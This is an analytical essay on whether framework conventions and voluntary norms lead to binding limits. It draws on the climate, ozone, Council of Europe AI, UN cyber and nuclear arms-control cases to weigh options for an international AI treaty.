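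The result was the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which required those countries to bring their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, over the years 2008 to 2012. Reporting helped a great deal, because common accounting rules allowed negotiators to combine six kinds of gas in one figure, and review teams could examine the national inventories. This made Kyoto closer to a verified limit than the sulphur protocol was. Kyoto also had a penalty, under which a country that exceeded its allowance by 10 million tonnes would lose 13 million from its allowance in the next period. But the country could demand a more generous allowance for that period or withdraw from the protocol.

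The Kyoto Protocol did not bind the largest emitters. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that set targets for industrialised countries without new commitments from developing ones in the same period, and the United States never ratified the protocol. China, which overtook the United States as the largest emitter about ten years later, had no target. Canada withdrew after falling far behind its target.

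Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. It must submit a new one every five years and report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to achieve the target. American negotiators wanted non-binding targets, partly because the Senate would have rejected a treaty with binding ones. Paris set softer limits than Kyoto but required more monitoring, extending detailed reporting to countries that had few obligations under Kyoto.

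The comparison with ozone helps explain why. Fossil fuels supported whole economies, and most companies that sold them had no profitable replacement to offer. A country that cut its emissions bore most of the cost but received a small share of the benefit, and Kyoto did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Better emissions inventories could not change these conditions.

| | What reporting and monitoring contributed | What else mattered | Result |
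|---|---|---|---|
| **Sulphur** | Showed whose emissions fell where, and made the Soviet option and the 1994 ceilings possible | Forest damage in West Germany, French nuclear power, the switch to gas | Binding cuts, later tailored to each country |
| **Ozone** | Baselines for the cuts, and regular assessments that supported stricter ones | Few producers, substitutes, trade measures, money for poorer countries | Phase-outs that parties can tighten without ratification |
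| **Climate** | Common accounting for the Kyoto targets, then for national pledges | High and uneven costs, US refusal, no targets for China or India | Binding targets for some, then self-chosen ones |

### Do states choose frameworks to avoid limits?

The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whose argument Villalobos and Maas take up, sees the need for a framework as a sign of political stalemate. If governments could agree on limits, they would write them into the first treaty, so any later protocol will probably be slow and difficult. A more suspicious version of this argument is that some governments want a framework because it sets no limits.

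The sulphur and ozone cases show that a stalemate over limits can end. Governments chose frameworks in 1979 and 1985 because they disagreed about limits, yet the first binding cuts followed in six years for sulphur and in less than three for ozone. Some governments that had blocked limits then accepted them. Deadlock when a framework is signed is therefore poor evidence that binding limits will never follow.

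But neither framework ended its deadlock alone. West Germany was responding to damage to its forests, and DuPont to its commercial prospects. Ten countries made their sulphur pledge outside the convention, and the United States was considering further CFC rules of its own, so the willing states would probably have acted anyway. The frameworks did more to bring in reluctant states, by providing a standing meeting, shared figures and, for Moscow, a form of limit it could accept. Villalobos and Maas cite another advantage, identified by the lawyer Timothy Meyer. A framework restricts a government's freedom to choose new negotiating partners for each issue, so the other members are assured of a place in later talks.

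Climate is the stronger case for the sceptics. Villalobos and Maas cite research that attributes delayed emissions cuts partly to the vagueness of the 1992 convention, and they warn that governments may treat a minimum obligation as a ceiling. Yet the United States refused binding targets before it signed the convention and refused them again when Kyoto set them, so it probably would not have accepted binding limits even if there had been no framework. The record suggests that a framework can prepare an agreement for governments whose interests change, but does little to change those interests when restraint is expensive.

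### Proposals for an AI framework convention

Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), urge governments to adopt a framework quickly because existing efforts are not on track to detect or prevent unacceptably dangerous systems. Their proposal covers sharing AI's benefits, reducing severe global risks and making legitimate decisions about AI's future, and it includes a protocol on safety and security.

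Villalobos and Maas expect that two rival treaties might emerge without a common framework. The United States and its allies would conclude one about the safety of models, with obligations light enough to protect their lead. China might organise another, about sharing benefits, with developing countries that felt excluded. A framework could commit both groups to both subjects in general terms without fixing detailed rules too early.

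They recognise that the usual design would be too slow and too weak for AI, so they propose a hybrid. Where states already agree, the first treaty would contain specific duties and some means of checking compliance. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste set a precedent by regulating shipments in detail and leaving liability to a later protocol. On other subjects, the AI treaty would list protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. The conference of the parties could develop a basic verification system without waiting for a protocol. Members could also make access to markets or to AI's benefits conditional on compliance.

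The weak point is the assumption about where states agree. Villalobos and Maas rely on UN resolutions that call for AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", and on what they see as growing support for prohibiting certain systems. Their suggested red lines include highly advanced AI that can plan over long periods or may be misaligned, meaning it may pursue goals its makers did not intend. A government can vote for trustworthy AI without accepting any such ban. A duty to negotiate by a certain date is also weaker than it looks, because no treaty can oblige the parties to agree. The Vienna resolution on ozone succeeded even though it was not binding.

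The adjustment procedure might be the most useful part of the ozone model to copy. Suppose a treaty capped training compute at 10²⁶ FLOP and better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, developers could do under the cap what had once required 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To keep the limit equally strict, the parties would have to lower the cap to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and waiting for every legislature to ratify each change would be impractical. But the United States and China would each fear that the other had assembled a majority against it, and both would probably demand a veto. Each adjustment would then have to wait until both agreed, though it still wouldn't need ratification.

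The AI industry resembles the CFC industry in that few companies make the most advanced chips or train the largest models. But unlike CFC makers, these companies have no substitute to sell, and governments see military and economic advantage in their products. The incentives are therefore more like those of climate policy, with military rivalry added.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's 2024 human-rights treaty is already a framework convention on AI. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the negotiations partly from interviews. Most governments preferred a loose text that many states might join to a strict one with few members. European Union negotiators could accept a loose text because the EU's own AI Act would bind EU member states anyway.

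The exemptions for private companies and national security came from different sides. The United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Japan, refused binding rules for private companies, while the EU wanted companies covered by default. American officials wanted national security covered, partly so that governments that abuse human rights could not join without accepting obligations in that area, but the European Commission had no mandate from EU members to agree.

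Article 3 of the AI convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires parties to apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, while the EU will apply the principles through the AI Act. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

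For frontier AI, this last exclusion may be the most important. Developers train a model before they release it, so most of the activity that a compute cap would restrict falls outside the convention.

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories but only one ratification. The EU, which is not a member of the Council, had deposited it in May. The United States signed under President Biden, and Hoxtell considers ratification under President Trump highly unlikely. China took no part in the negotiations. Villalobos and Maas point out that countries outside the original group can join only if all the existing parties consent, although Hoxtell describes the treaty as open to every state.

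The convention permits later limits but does not require anyone to negotiate them. Under its preamble, "further instruments" may supplement it. An early Council of Europe draft specified that these could be "binding or non-binding", but the final version omits those words. Under Article 23 (Council of Europe, 2024), the parties will consult periodically and consider whether to supplement or amend the treaty. The convention has no list of protocols, no deadline and no counterpart to the Montreal adjustment procedure. Article 16 mentions bans, but it leaves each government to assess whether any use of AI is so incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law that it needs one.

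Members must report on how they are implementing the convention within two years of joining and periodically after that. Those reports could help governments compare their rules on discrimination, privacy or automated decisions, and might one day support a stricter protocol on those subjects. They would not show how much compute a country had used to train its most advanced models, and the convention gives no one the right to obtain that information.

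## Did voluntary cyber norms displace a cyber treaty?

In 1998 Russia asked the United Nations to consider rules against "information weapons". Twenty-eight years later, no treaty specifically limits what governments may do to one another's computer networks. Governments have instead agreed on eleven voluntary norms, a directory of officials to contact after an incident, and a permanent forum for discussing both. Of the cases so far, this one looks most like substitution, because one side kept asking for a binding text and the other kept offering a voluntary one.

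### Two tracks at the UN

In 1998, Russia proposed that the UN General Assembly ask governments whether they should ban the development and use of particularly dangerous information weapons. The Assembly adopted a milder version without a vote, asking only for views on possible principles. The United States saw no need for new rules, and from 2005 to 2008 it cast the only vote against Russia's annual resolution on the subject. The first group of government experts disbanded in 2005 without producing a report.

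The United States became more cooperative under President Obama, and the expert groups began to agree. They had between 15 and 25 members, met behind closed doors and could report only if every member consented. The 2013 report affirmed that existing international law, in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace. The 2015 report added the eleven norms, which Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes as the main output of the UN's work on the subject. Under these norms, states should not damage infrastructure that another country's public depends on, attack its computer emergency teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations.

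The next group failed in June 2017. Western experts wanted to spell out how existing law applied, including the right of self-defence and the laws of war. Cuba's expert objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations, and Russia and China also resisted. The governments that wanted a new treaty were thus reluctant to spell out the law that already bound them, and the governments pressing for that did not want a new treaty. The dispute was therefore not simply between supporters and opponents of binding law.

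In 2018 the Assembly passed two rival resolutions. The American resolution created another expert group, and the Russian one created an open-ended working group that any UN member could join. Both groups reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the norms. A second working group then met for four years, and in July 2025 it agreed on a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, to succeed it.

| | Expert and working groups | Russian proposals |
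|---|---|---|
| **1998–2008** | First expert group ends without a report | Annual resolution, from 1998 |
| **2009–2013** | Reports of 2010 and 2013 | Voluntary code of conduct and draft convention, both 2011 |
| **2014–2015** | Eleven voluntary norms | Revised code of conduct |
| **2016–2021** | Failure in 2017, then two parallel groups | Resolution creating the first open-ended group |
| **2021–2025** | Contact directory, plan for a permanent forum | Updated outline of a convention, 2023 |
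| **2026** | Global Mechanism begins work | Draft resolution favouring a binding treaty |

Russia pushed less for a binding treaty than its reputation suggests. The code of conduct it co-sponsored with China was voluntary. Russia published its draft Convention on International Information Security in the same year, but it used its majorities in the General Assembly to create working groups rather than to open negotiations on that text. Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria co-sponsored the updated outline of the convention that Russia submitted in 2023, but China did not.

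### The Global Mechanism's first year

The new forum works in five-year cycles, with a plenary session each year and a review conference provisionally set for 2031. Its organisational session in March 2026 left many questions about how it would operate, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. ("ICT" stands for information and communications technologies, the UN's term for the subject.)

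The first substantive plenary, in July, reopened the old argument. *Всемирный механизм в действии* ("The Global Mechanism in Action"), a report in the Russian daily Kommersant, says that Russia and several other countries wanted any new rules to be legally binding, while most Western states, led by the United States, insisted that they be voluntary. When delegates described the threats they saw, the American representative named Iran. The European Union accused Russia of aggressive cyber operations, and Russia called the accusations fabricated. China complained that Western states were discussing the cyber abilities of the most advanced AI models in a small group instead of at the UN. Other delegations preferred to leave AI governance to other UN bodies, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

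Governments also fought over who could attend. Any one government can block an applicant without giving a reason. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that 50 of the 92 non-governmental organisations that applied failed to gain entry, and that Russia alone had objected to 43. Hakmeh and Kaspar's own organisations were among those excluded. European countries in turn rejected some Russian applicants.

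In October the dispute moved to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Russia submitted a draft resolution that favoured a legally binding treaty based on national sovereignty. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that France opposed it, and that Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control from outside a forum it could not control from within. Russia called the wording neutral. The Mechanism's two thematic groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and the other on helping poorer countries protect theirs, have yet to begin, but UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled them for 7 to 11 December 2026.

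### The charge against the norms

Critics of the process start with the record of compliance. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly endorsed the expert report that contained the norms. The same day, hackers cut the electricity to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over operations that included the Ukrainian power attack and NotPetya. NotPetya was a destructive program released in Ukraine in 2017 that spread around the world. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks.

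Like Russia, China and the United States are suspected of hacking other countries' infrastructure. American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had broken into US energy, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a conflict. China denies this. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had put malware in Russia's power grid, but President Trump denied the report. Meyer cites the widespread planting of malware in adversaries' infrastructure as evidence that the norms have often been "honoured in the breach".

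Installing malware in infrastructure without activating it shows the norms' weakness, though it perhaps doesn't breach them. Under the infrastructure norm, states should not conduct operations that intentionally damage infrastructure or impair its services, contrary to their obligations under international law. A government that installs malware and never activates it has arguably done neither. The norm also relies on existing law without settling what that law forbids. The experts could agree on this wording in 2015 because each government could read its own conduct as compatible with it.

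Violating the norms does have some consequences. In mid-July 2026, a few days before the plenary, the EU and Britain imposed sanctions on nine people and four organisations from Russia over alleged attacks on Ukraine and EU members. Such sanctions and indictments have become routine, but they seem to have changed little, since the accused officers rarely travel abroad and their employers do not need Western bank accounts. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* concludes that states have agreed on more and more texts over three decades without meaningfully changing their behaviour. However, nobody knows how many attacks governments considered and called off, so the visible breaches cannot show that the norms had no effect.

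A second complaint is that the norms give governments a respectable reason to refuse a treaty. Western diplomats say states should implement what they have agreed before they negotiate anything new. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* describes a division between states that consider the existing framework sufficient and those that want binding obligations. This division has carried over into the Global Mechanism, which decides by consensus, so a government content with voluntary norms can block binding obligations there by withholding its consent.

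Others think the talks have become an end in themselves. Meyer, who mostly welcomes the Global Mechanism, notes with some irony that the last working group declared both itself and its successor to be confidence-building measures. By that definition, holding a meeting counts as success. CircleID warns of a permanent forum for "diplomatic non-commitments". That is a real risk for a body whose meetings are already scheduled to 2031 and whose members disagree about its purpose. But the earlier, temporary groups did not produce a treaty either.

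### Which treaty was available?

The norms could have displaced a treaty only if the main cyber powers might otherwise have accepted one. The text on offer was Russia's, and Western governments objected first to its subject. They used the term cybersecurity, meaning the protection of networks and data, while Russia used information security, which also covers what people read. Under the 2011 code, states would help curb information that undermined other countries' political stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". Under the draft convention of the same year, psychological campaigns against a population counted as part of information war. A government that signed could have faced demands to silence foreign broadcasters, exiled dissidents or its own newspapers.

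This gap has narrowed somewhat. Since Russia interfered in the 2016 American election, Western governments have also complained of hostile information campaigns, and in its 2025 report the working group expressed concern about covert campaigns to influence other states. Objecting to secret operations by foreign governments is still much narrower than objecting to content as such.

Verification was a further obstacle. An inspector can count tanks without making them less usable. A cyber weapon, however, is usually code plus knowledge of a flaw in the target's software. If an inspector from the target country saw either, that country could repair the flaw and make the weapon useless. The code also fits on a memory stick, and a program that steals data may need only small changes to erase data instead. The American legal scholar Jack Goldsmith argued in 2011 that these problems made a serious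 cyber treaty unrealistic.

A treaty could avoid the counting problem by prohibiting certain uses, such as attacks on hospitals, and leaving possession alone. Checking compliance would then depend on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack. Investigators compare code with earlier attacks, trace servers and payments, and sometimes read the attackers' messages. They are often confident in their conclusions, but the best evidence tends to come from spying, and governments withhold it to protect their sources. The Russian delegate could therefore dismiss the European accusations in July by saying that the accusers had shown no proof. Russia's 2011 draft provided for information exchanges and consultations, but not for inspectors or an agreed attribution procedure. If it had become binding, it would have resembled the Biological Weapons Convention, which makes a broad promise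 but has no way to check that states keep it.

Supporters of a treaty could fairly answer that the Russian draft was only an opening position, and that Western governments never offered one of their own. Microsoft did. In February 2017 its president, Brad Smith, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would oblige governments to spare civilians and would be supported by an independent organisation to investigate attacks. No major power took up the idea. Late in 2018 the company joined the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a voluntary declaration sponsored by France. Microsoft thus went from campaigning for a binding treaty to promoting a voluntary text, as the substitute view would predict. But it had found no important government to sponsor its treaty before the Paris Call existed, so the declaration probably gave the company something else to promote rather than a reason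 to drop the treaty.

The best evidence against displacement is that the United States was already voting against Russia's resolutions in 2005, five years before the first successful expert report and ten years before the eleven norms, so it cannot have been relying on those norms then. It opposed the resolutions because its networks gave it an advantage in espionage and because it distrusted Russia's aims on content, and neither reason depended on what the expert groups later produced.

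### What the contact lines have delivered

Cyber confidence-building measures have a better record than the norms, partly because they commit states to less. In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange technical warnings between their computer emergency teams, to pass messages about cyber incidents over a link built for nuclear risk reduction, and to open a direct telephone line between senior officials. The Obama administration used the nuclear link on 31 October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. American officials saw no attack on the voting itself a week later, although leaks of stolen emails continued. It is not known whether the message deterred anything.

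By 2016, the participating states of the OSCE, which include Russia and the United States, had adopted sixteen voluntary cyber measures, among them a network of contact points. The UN's global Points of Contact Directory has operated since May 2024 and lists diplomats and technical experts whom other governments can reach after an incident. Meyer counts it among the more tangible results of the working group. Governments have agreed on a standard form for messages and periodically test the list to make sure somebody answers.

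A working contact directory matters most to countries that had no such contacts before. If a small state's hospital systems fail, it can find the right official in the country where the attack seems to originate and ask for help before accusing anyone. If such exchanges have calmed a dispute, the governments involved would probably keep quiet about it. Joining the directory reveals little about a government's intentions, since a state planning an attack would join too. Russia is among the directory's strongest supporters. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), published by the Russian information security association NAIIS, reports that the Russian delegation particularly emphasized improving the directory in July, alongside its call for binding agreements.

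The tests of the directory also differ from the trials that informed arms treaties, because they only check whether a line of communication works. A treaty on use would need a joint exercise in which rival governments investigate an attack together and compare their conclusions about who did it, and nobody has organised one.

### A binding treaty on crime

While diplomats in one committee argued about state conduct, others negotiated a binding cyber treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. States that join must criminalise acts such as breaking into computer systems and online fraud, and must help one another collect electronic evidence. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

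The UN cybercrime convention also began as a Russian proposal. Western governments replied that a suitable treaty already existed, the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention. In December 2019 the General Assembly nevertheless voted by 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to set up a negotiating committee. The opponents took part and changed the text a great deal. Russia's 2021 draft listed more than twenty offences, including some on extremism and incitement to subversion. The final list is about half as long, leaves those out and follows the Budapest Convention closely. The Assembly adopted the new convention without a vote, though human-rights organisations still object to its broad powers to collect and share data.

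The cybercrime treaty weakens both sides of the argument about norms. Western governments answered proposals for a treaty on crime, as they did on state conduct, by saying "We already have a text." That did not prevent a treaty on crime, so the reply is less of an obstacle than critics of the norms suppose. But Western governments also negotiated over a Russian draft they did not want and reached a text they could accept, so they cannot say with much confidence that a treaty on state conduct was bound to be about censorship.

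The two efforts had different outcomes mostly because they covered different subjects. The cybercrime convention restricts private criminals, so governments could sign it without giving up any of their intelligence services' tools. It can also help any two countries that join, whereas a limit on state operations achieves little if the strongest cyber powers stay outside. A majority in the General Assembly can create a negotiating committee, but it cannot make those powers join a treaty.

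Legal force also does not solve the hardest cybercrime cases. CircleID gives the example of fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020 and which local authorities in some places protect. The convention relies on cooperation between governments, so it is of limited use where a government is complicit.

### Where the norms did get in the way

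If the norms had displaced a treaty, there should be some sign that governments were open to one and then turned against it because of the norms. The American votes suggest the opposite. The norms also had little public pressure to relieve, since no mass movement has ever demanded a cyber treaty. Officials cite the norms far more often to accuse other states than to defend their own offensive forces. In July, for example, China accused an unnamed state, evidently the United States, of breaking a taboo by openly threatening other countries' infrastructure.

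Russia, which has called for a binding treaty, sponsored both open-ended working groups, and this counts against the idea that treaty opponents captured the forum. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2025) praised the second group's relevance and effectiveness when it finished. NAIIS says that the Global Mechanism's most important function is to move states towards binding obligations. Treaty supporters in Moscow thus treat the voluntary process as a stepping stone, at least in public. Russia may never have wanted a treaty that would restrict its own operations, and may have found it useful simply to demand one. Its diplomats' private papers might settle the matter, but they are closed.

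The clearest sign of substitution is in customary law. The norm against letting others misuse one's territory resembles an old legal duty of due diligence, and CircleID treats it as already binding. The British government disagreed in a June 2021 statement, reasoning that because states had described this duty as a non-binding norm, there was not yet enough practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace. It used the norm's voluntary status to deny that a binding rule existed, which is what critics of soft law warn about. France and Germany, among others, accept the duty as law, so the norm has not settled the question, but it has given states that deny the duty is binding an argument they would otherwise have lacked.

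The norms have also done little to prepare for a treaty. Governments have not agreed on what counts as an attack or exchanged figures on their offensive units that could be used to set a cap, and accusations between the main powers have grown sharper. A treaty remains formally possible. According to a United Nations transcript, the agenda item for the Mechanism's debate on international law includes the "possible future elaboration of additional legally binding obligations". A separate discussion covered by Digital Watch raised the narrower possibility of making some norms binding one sector at a time. A ban on attacking hospitals, for instance, would avoid the dispute over content, though governments would still need a way to establish who had broken it.

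As an intermediate step, Meyer proposes that governments review one another's observance of the norms, as they already do with human rights in the UN Human Rights Council. Such reviews would not expose secret operations, but they would put pressure on governments that say implementation must come before new rules. If one of those governments refused to let others examine its own implementation, the critics would have better evidence than they have now.

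## Did arms control stop arms races or only manage them?

Governments have never signed a limit on their own cyber operations, but they have signed many on nuclear weapons. Some critics think those treaties helped the arms race continue. If the critics are right, a confidence-building measure could lead to a binding treaty, as its supporters hope, and the treaty could still fail to slow the competition.

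### What the critics claim

Alva Myrdal led Sweden's delegation to the Geneva disarmament talks from 1962 to 1973. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), she accused the superpowers of a kind of collusion. She argued that both wanted to keep their lead over other countries, so each made proposals it knew the other would reject, and both signed partial agreements that regulated the arms race while reassuring the public. Critics make a similar charge against AI summits.

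Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations who had helped found arms control theory, was more concerned with who benefited. In the 1970s he still thought the superpowers' agreements lowered the risk of nuclear war, but he objected that they also preserved the existing distribution of power, since two states claimed the right to manage weapons that others were supposed to do without.

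The strategist Colin Gray thought arms control too weak to do much good. In *House of Cards* (1992) he argued that states hostile enough to need limits are too hostile to agree on useful ones, and that friendlier states can agree but hardly need to. CNAS makes the milder claim that trust is hardest to find in the rivalries that most need limits. Arms Control Wonk (2018), a specialist blog, observes that major powers have seen less use in arms control as friction between them has grown.

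More recent historians treat arms control as one way states compete. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims governments bring to negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage. A state seeking advantage tries to restrict the weapons its rival is better at making. In the 1920s, for example, the United States and Britain held Japan to six tons of capital ships for every ten of their own. Maurer does not see this as mere cynicism, because a government that believes its rival is the likely aggressor can think its own superiority keeps the peace.

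Brendan Green's *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) uses declassified documents to apply a similar idea to American policy from 1969 to 1979. Scott Sagan, reviewing the book in *Book Review Roundtable*, which Mahnken introduces, explains that American leaders doubted their political system could match Soviet production, so they used agreements to cap the size of arsenals and left themselves free to improve the technology. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, objects that Green attacks a straw-man version of the theory he wants to refute, but finds the archival material revealing.

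These claims need different evidence. Myrdal's claim requires evidence that the two governments preferred a regulated race to a real limit, and Green's requires evidence that Washington was trying to gain an advantage over Moscow. Bull's could be true of a treaty that made war less likely. Gray's would be weaker if bitter rivals had accepted limits that required them to give something up.

### The test ban of 1963

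The Limited Test Ban Treaty left the United States and the Soviet Union free to test underground, and they did so about as often as they had tested in the late 1950s.

| Years | US tests | Soviet tests | Combined average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1955–1958** | 145 | 65 | 53 |
| **1959–1960** (voluntary pause) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1961–1962** | 106 | 138 | 122 |
| **1964–1970** (after the treaty) | 314 | 110 | 61 |

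The United States and the Soviet Union conducted 568 nuclear tests up to the end of 1963 and 1,177 from 1964 to 1992, so about two-thirds came after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. An earlier voluntary pause, which had no legal force and no inspectors, stopped more testing while it lasted than the treaty did. But it ended after less than three years, when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. None of the treaty's three original parties has tested in the atmosphere since 1963, although France, which never joined, did so until 1974 and China until 1980.

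Getting the treaty through the US Senate also required concessions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on four "safeguards", including a vigorous programme of underground tests and well-funded weapons laboratories. President Kennedy agreed to them, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. These concessions are good evidence for one of Myrdal's points, since officials could afterwards defend underground testing as part of the bargain.

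The partial ban may also have weakened support for a full one. In a 1984 article, the historian Paul Boyer described a sharp fall in American concern about nuclear weapons after 1963. He cited polls in which 64 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, and only 16 per cent in 1964. Fallout had frightened parents because radioactive strontium was turning up in milk and in children's teeth, and underground tests produced very little fallout. But Boyer listed the treaty's reassurance as one of several causes, and protesters soon turned to the Vietnam War.

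The partial treaty probably did not displace a full test ban in 1963, because the two sides were not close to agreeing on one. Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, and Moscow would accept no more than three. A compromise on inspections might still have failed, because the Joint Chiefs opposed a full ban and a third of the senators could have blocked it. But the partial treaty may have made a full ban harder to achieve later. When President Carter reopened negotiations in 1977, the weapons laboratories and the military lobbied against a ban, and there was no longer any fallout to mobilise its supporters.

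### SALT I and the warheads it left out

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in May 1972, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile-defence sites, later reduced to one. The Interim Agreement, meant to last five years, froze the number of long-range missile launchers (silos on land and tubes on submarines). It did not cover bombers or the number of warheads a missile could carry.

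| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Land-based launchers permitted** | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| **Submarine launchers permitted, at most** | 710 | 950 |
| **Strategic warheads, 1972** (Pentagon estimate) | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| **Strategic warheads, 1979** (Pentagon estimate) | 9,200 | 5,000 |

The American warhead total rose by about 60 per cent in seven years, and the Soviet total doubled. Most of the growth came from multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. Starting in 1970, the United States fitted 550 land-based missiles with three warheads each and 496 submarine missiles with about ten each. This raised the number of targets those missiles could strike from 1,046 to about 6,600 without adding any launchers.

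Negotiators had discussed banning MIRVs in 1970. The United States, which had already tested its system, proposed to ban testing and deployment but not production, and insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union. Moscow, which had not yet tested one, proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing. Each proposal suited the government that made it and was unacceptable to the other. This pattern fits Myrdal's account, but it fits Green's at least as well. American leaders thought they were ahead in this technology and did not want to give it up.

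The American lead in MIRVs was short-lived. Soviet MIRVs entered service in 1975, on missiles large enough to carry more warheads than American missiles could. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks, said in December 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

As in 1963, an arms control agreement helped secure funding for new weapons. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress in 1972 that his support for SALT I depended on money for the Trident submarine, the B-1 bomber and other programmes. He also asked for a new cruise missile, a type of weapon the agreement did not mention.

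SALT I did not start the growth in warheads, since the United States had flight-tested MIRVs in 1968, before the talks began. No one can say how many launchers the Soviet Union would have built without the freeze. It had gone from roughly 300 land-based missiles in 1966 to about 1,500 in 1971, but the building was already levelling off when the two governments signed. By the standard of depth that Downs and colleagues use, the launcher freeze probably required little of either side. SALT I did not cause the competition, but it is fair to say that it legitimised it, at least in Washington, where the Pentagon used the agreement to justify its budget.

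### Was the aim ever fewer weapons?

Defenders of arms control answer that Myrdal judged it by the wrong standard. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave arms control three purposes: to make war less likely, to limit the violence if war came, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. They allowed that an agreement might increase some forces, if these were harder to destroy in a surprise attack and so left neither side tempted to strike first. On this view, arms control can succeed by managing a race without ending it. Maurer places Bull's early work in the same tradition.

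The ABM Treaty does well by this standard. A country that cannot shield its cities from retaliation has less reason to attack, and its rival, with no shield to get through, has less reason to build extra missiles. But the Interim Agreement fails the standard its own defenders use, because it did not limit MIRVs, which make a first strike more attractive.

Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys only 50 silos and has none left against the other side's 50. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and still have 80. Submarines, which an attacker cannot easily find, kept this from being a sensible plan. Still, arms control theorists had good reason to consider a limit on MIRVs, which let one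 missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets, more urgent than a limit on launchers. SALT I limited launchers instead. Maurer notes that people who value stability tend to distrust partial measures for this reason.

Actual cuts came later. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. Disarmament advocates praised it as a first step although, as Maurer points out, it covered only two countries and only their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules, when each had more than 10,000. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had 12,241 in January 2025, as quoted in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Treaties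 account for only part of the fall, since both governments scrapped thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty.

Gray's followers can say that these cuts came when the rivalry was already ending, and so were no longer much needed. The dates partly support them, since the deepest limits, such as those on conventional forces in Europe, came after Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. But the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Disarmament* quotes Gorbachev as saying that the decision to reduce arms was itself an important step towards ending the confrontation. The ABM Treaty is also hard to reconcile with Gray's rule, because two hostile governments concluded it while American forces were mining North Vietnam's harbours. It lasted for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

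Maurer attributes such agreements to the several purposes they served at once. Some American supporters of the ABM Treaty wanted disarmament, some wanted stability and others wanted to stop a Soviet programme. If he is right, competitive motives do not rule out a treaty, and a limit that offered neither side any advantage might find few supporters in either capital. A treaty would also be in danger once one side stopped benefiting from it, even if the other had not cheated.

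### Promises to negotiate further

Partial treaties often include a promise to negotiate a fuller agreement later. If partial agreements work as stepping stones, these clauses should help bring fuller agreements about, and three of them have been in place for more than fifty years.

| Treaty | What the parties promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963** (preamble) | To continue negotiating an end to all nuclear tests | Full ban opened for signature in 1996, still not in force |
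| **Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968** (Article VI) | To negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament | Cuts from 1987, no negotiations in late 2026 |
| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** (Article IX) | To negotiate in good faith towards an early ban on chemical weapons | Verified ban opened for signature in 1993, in force since 1997 |

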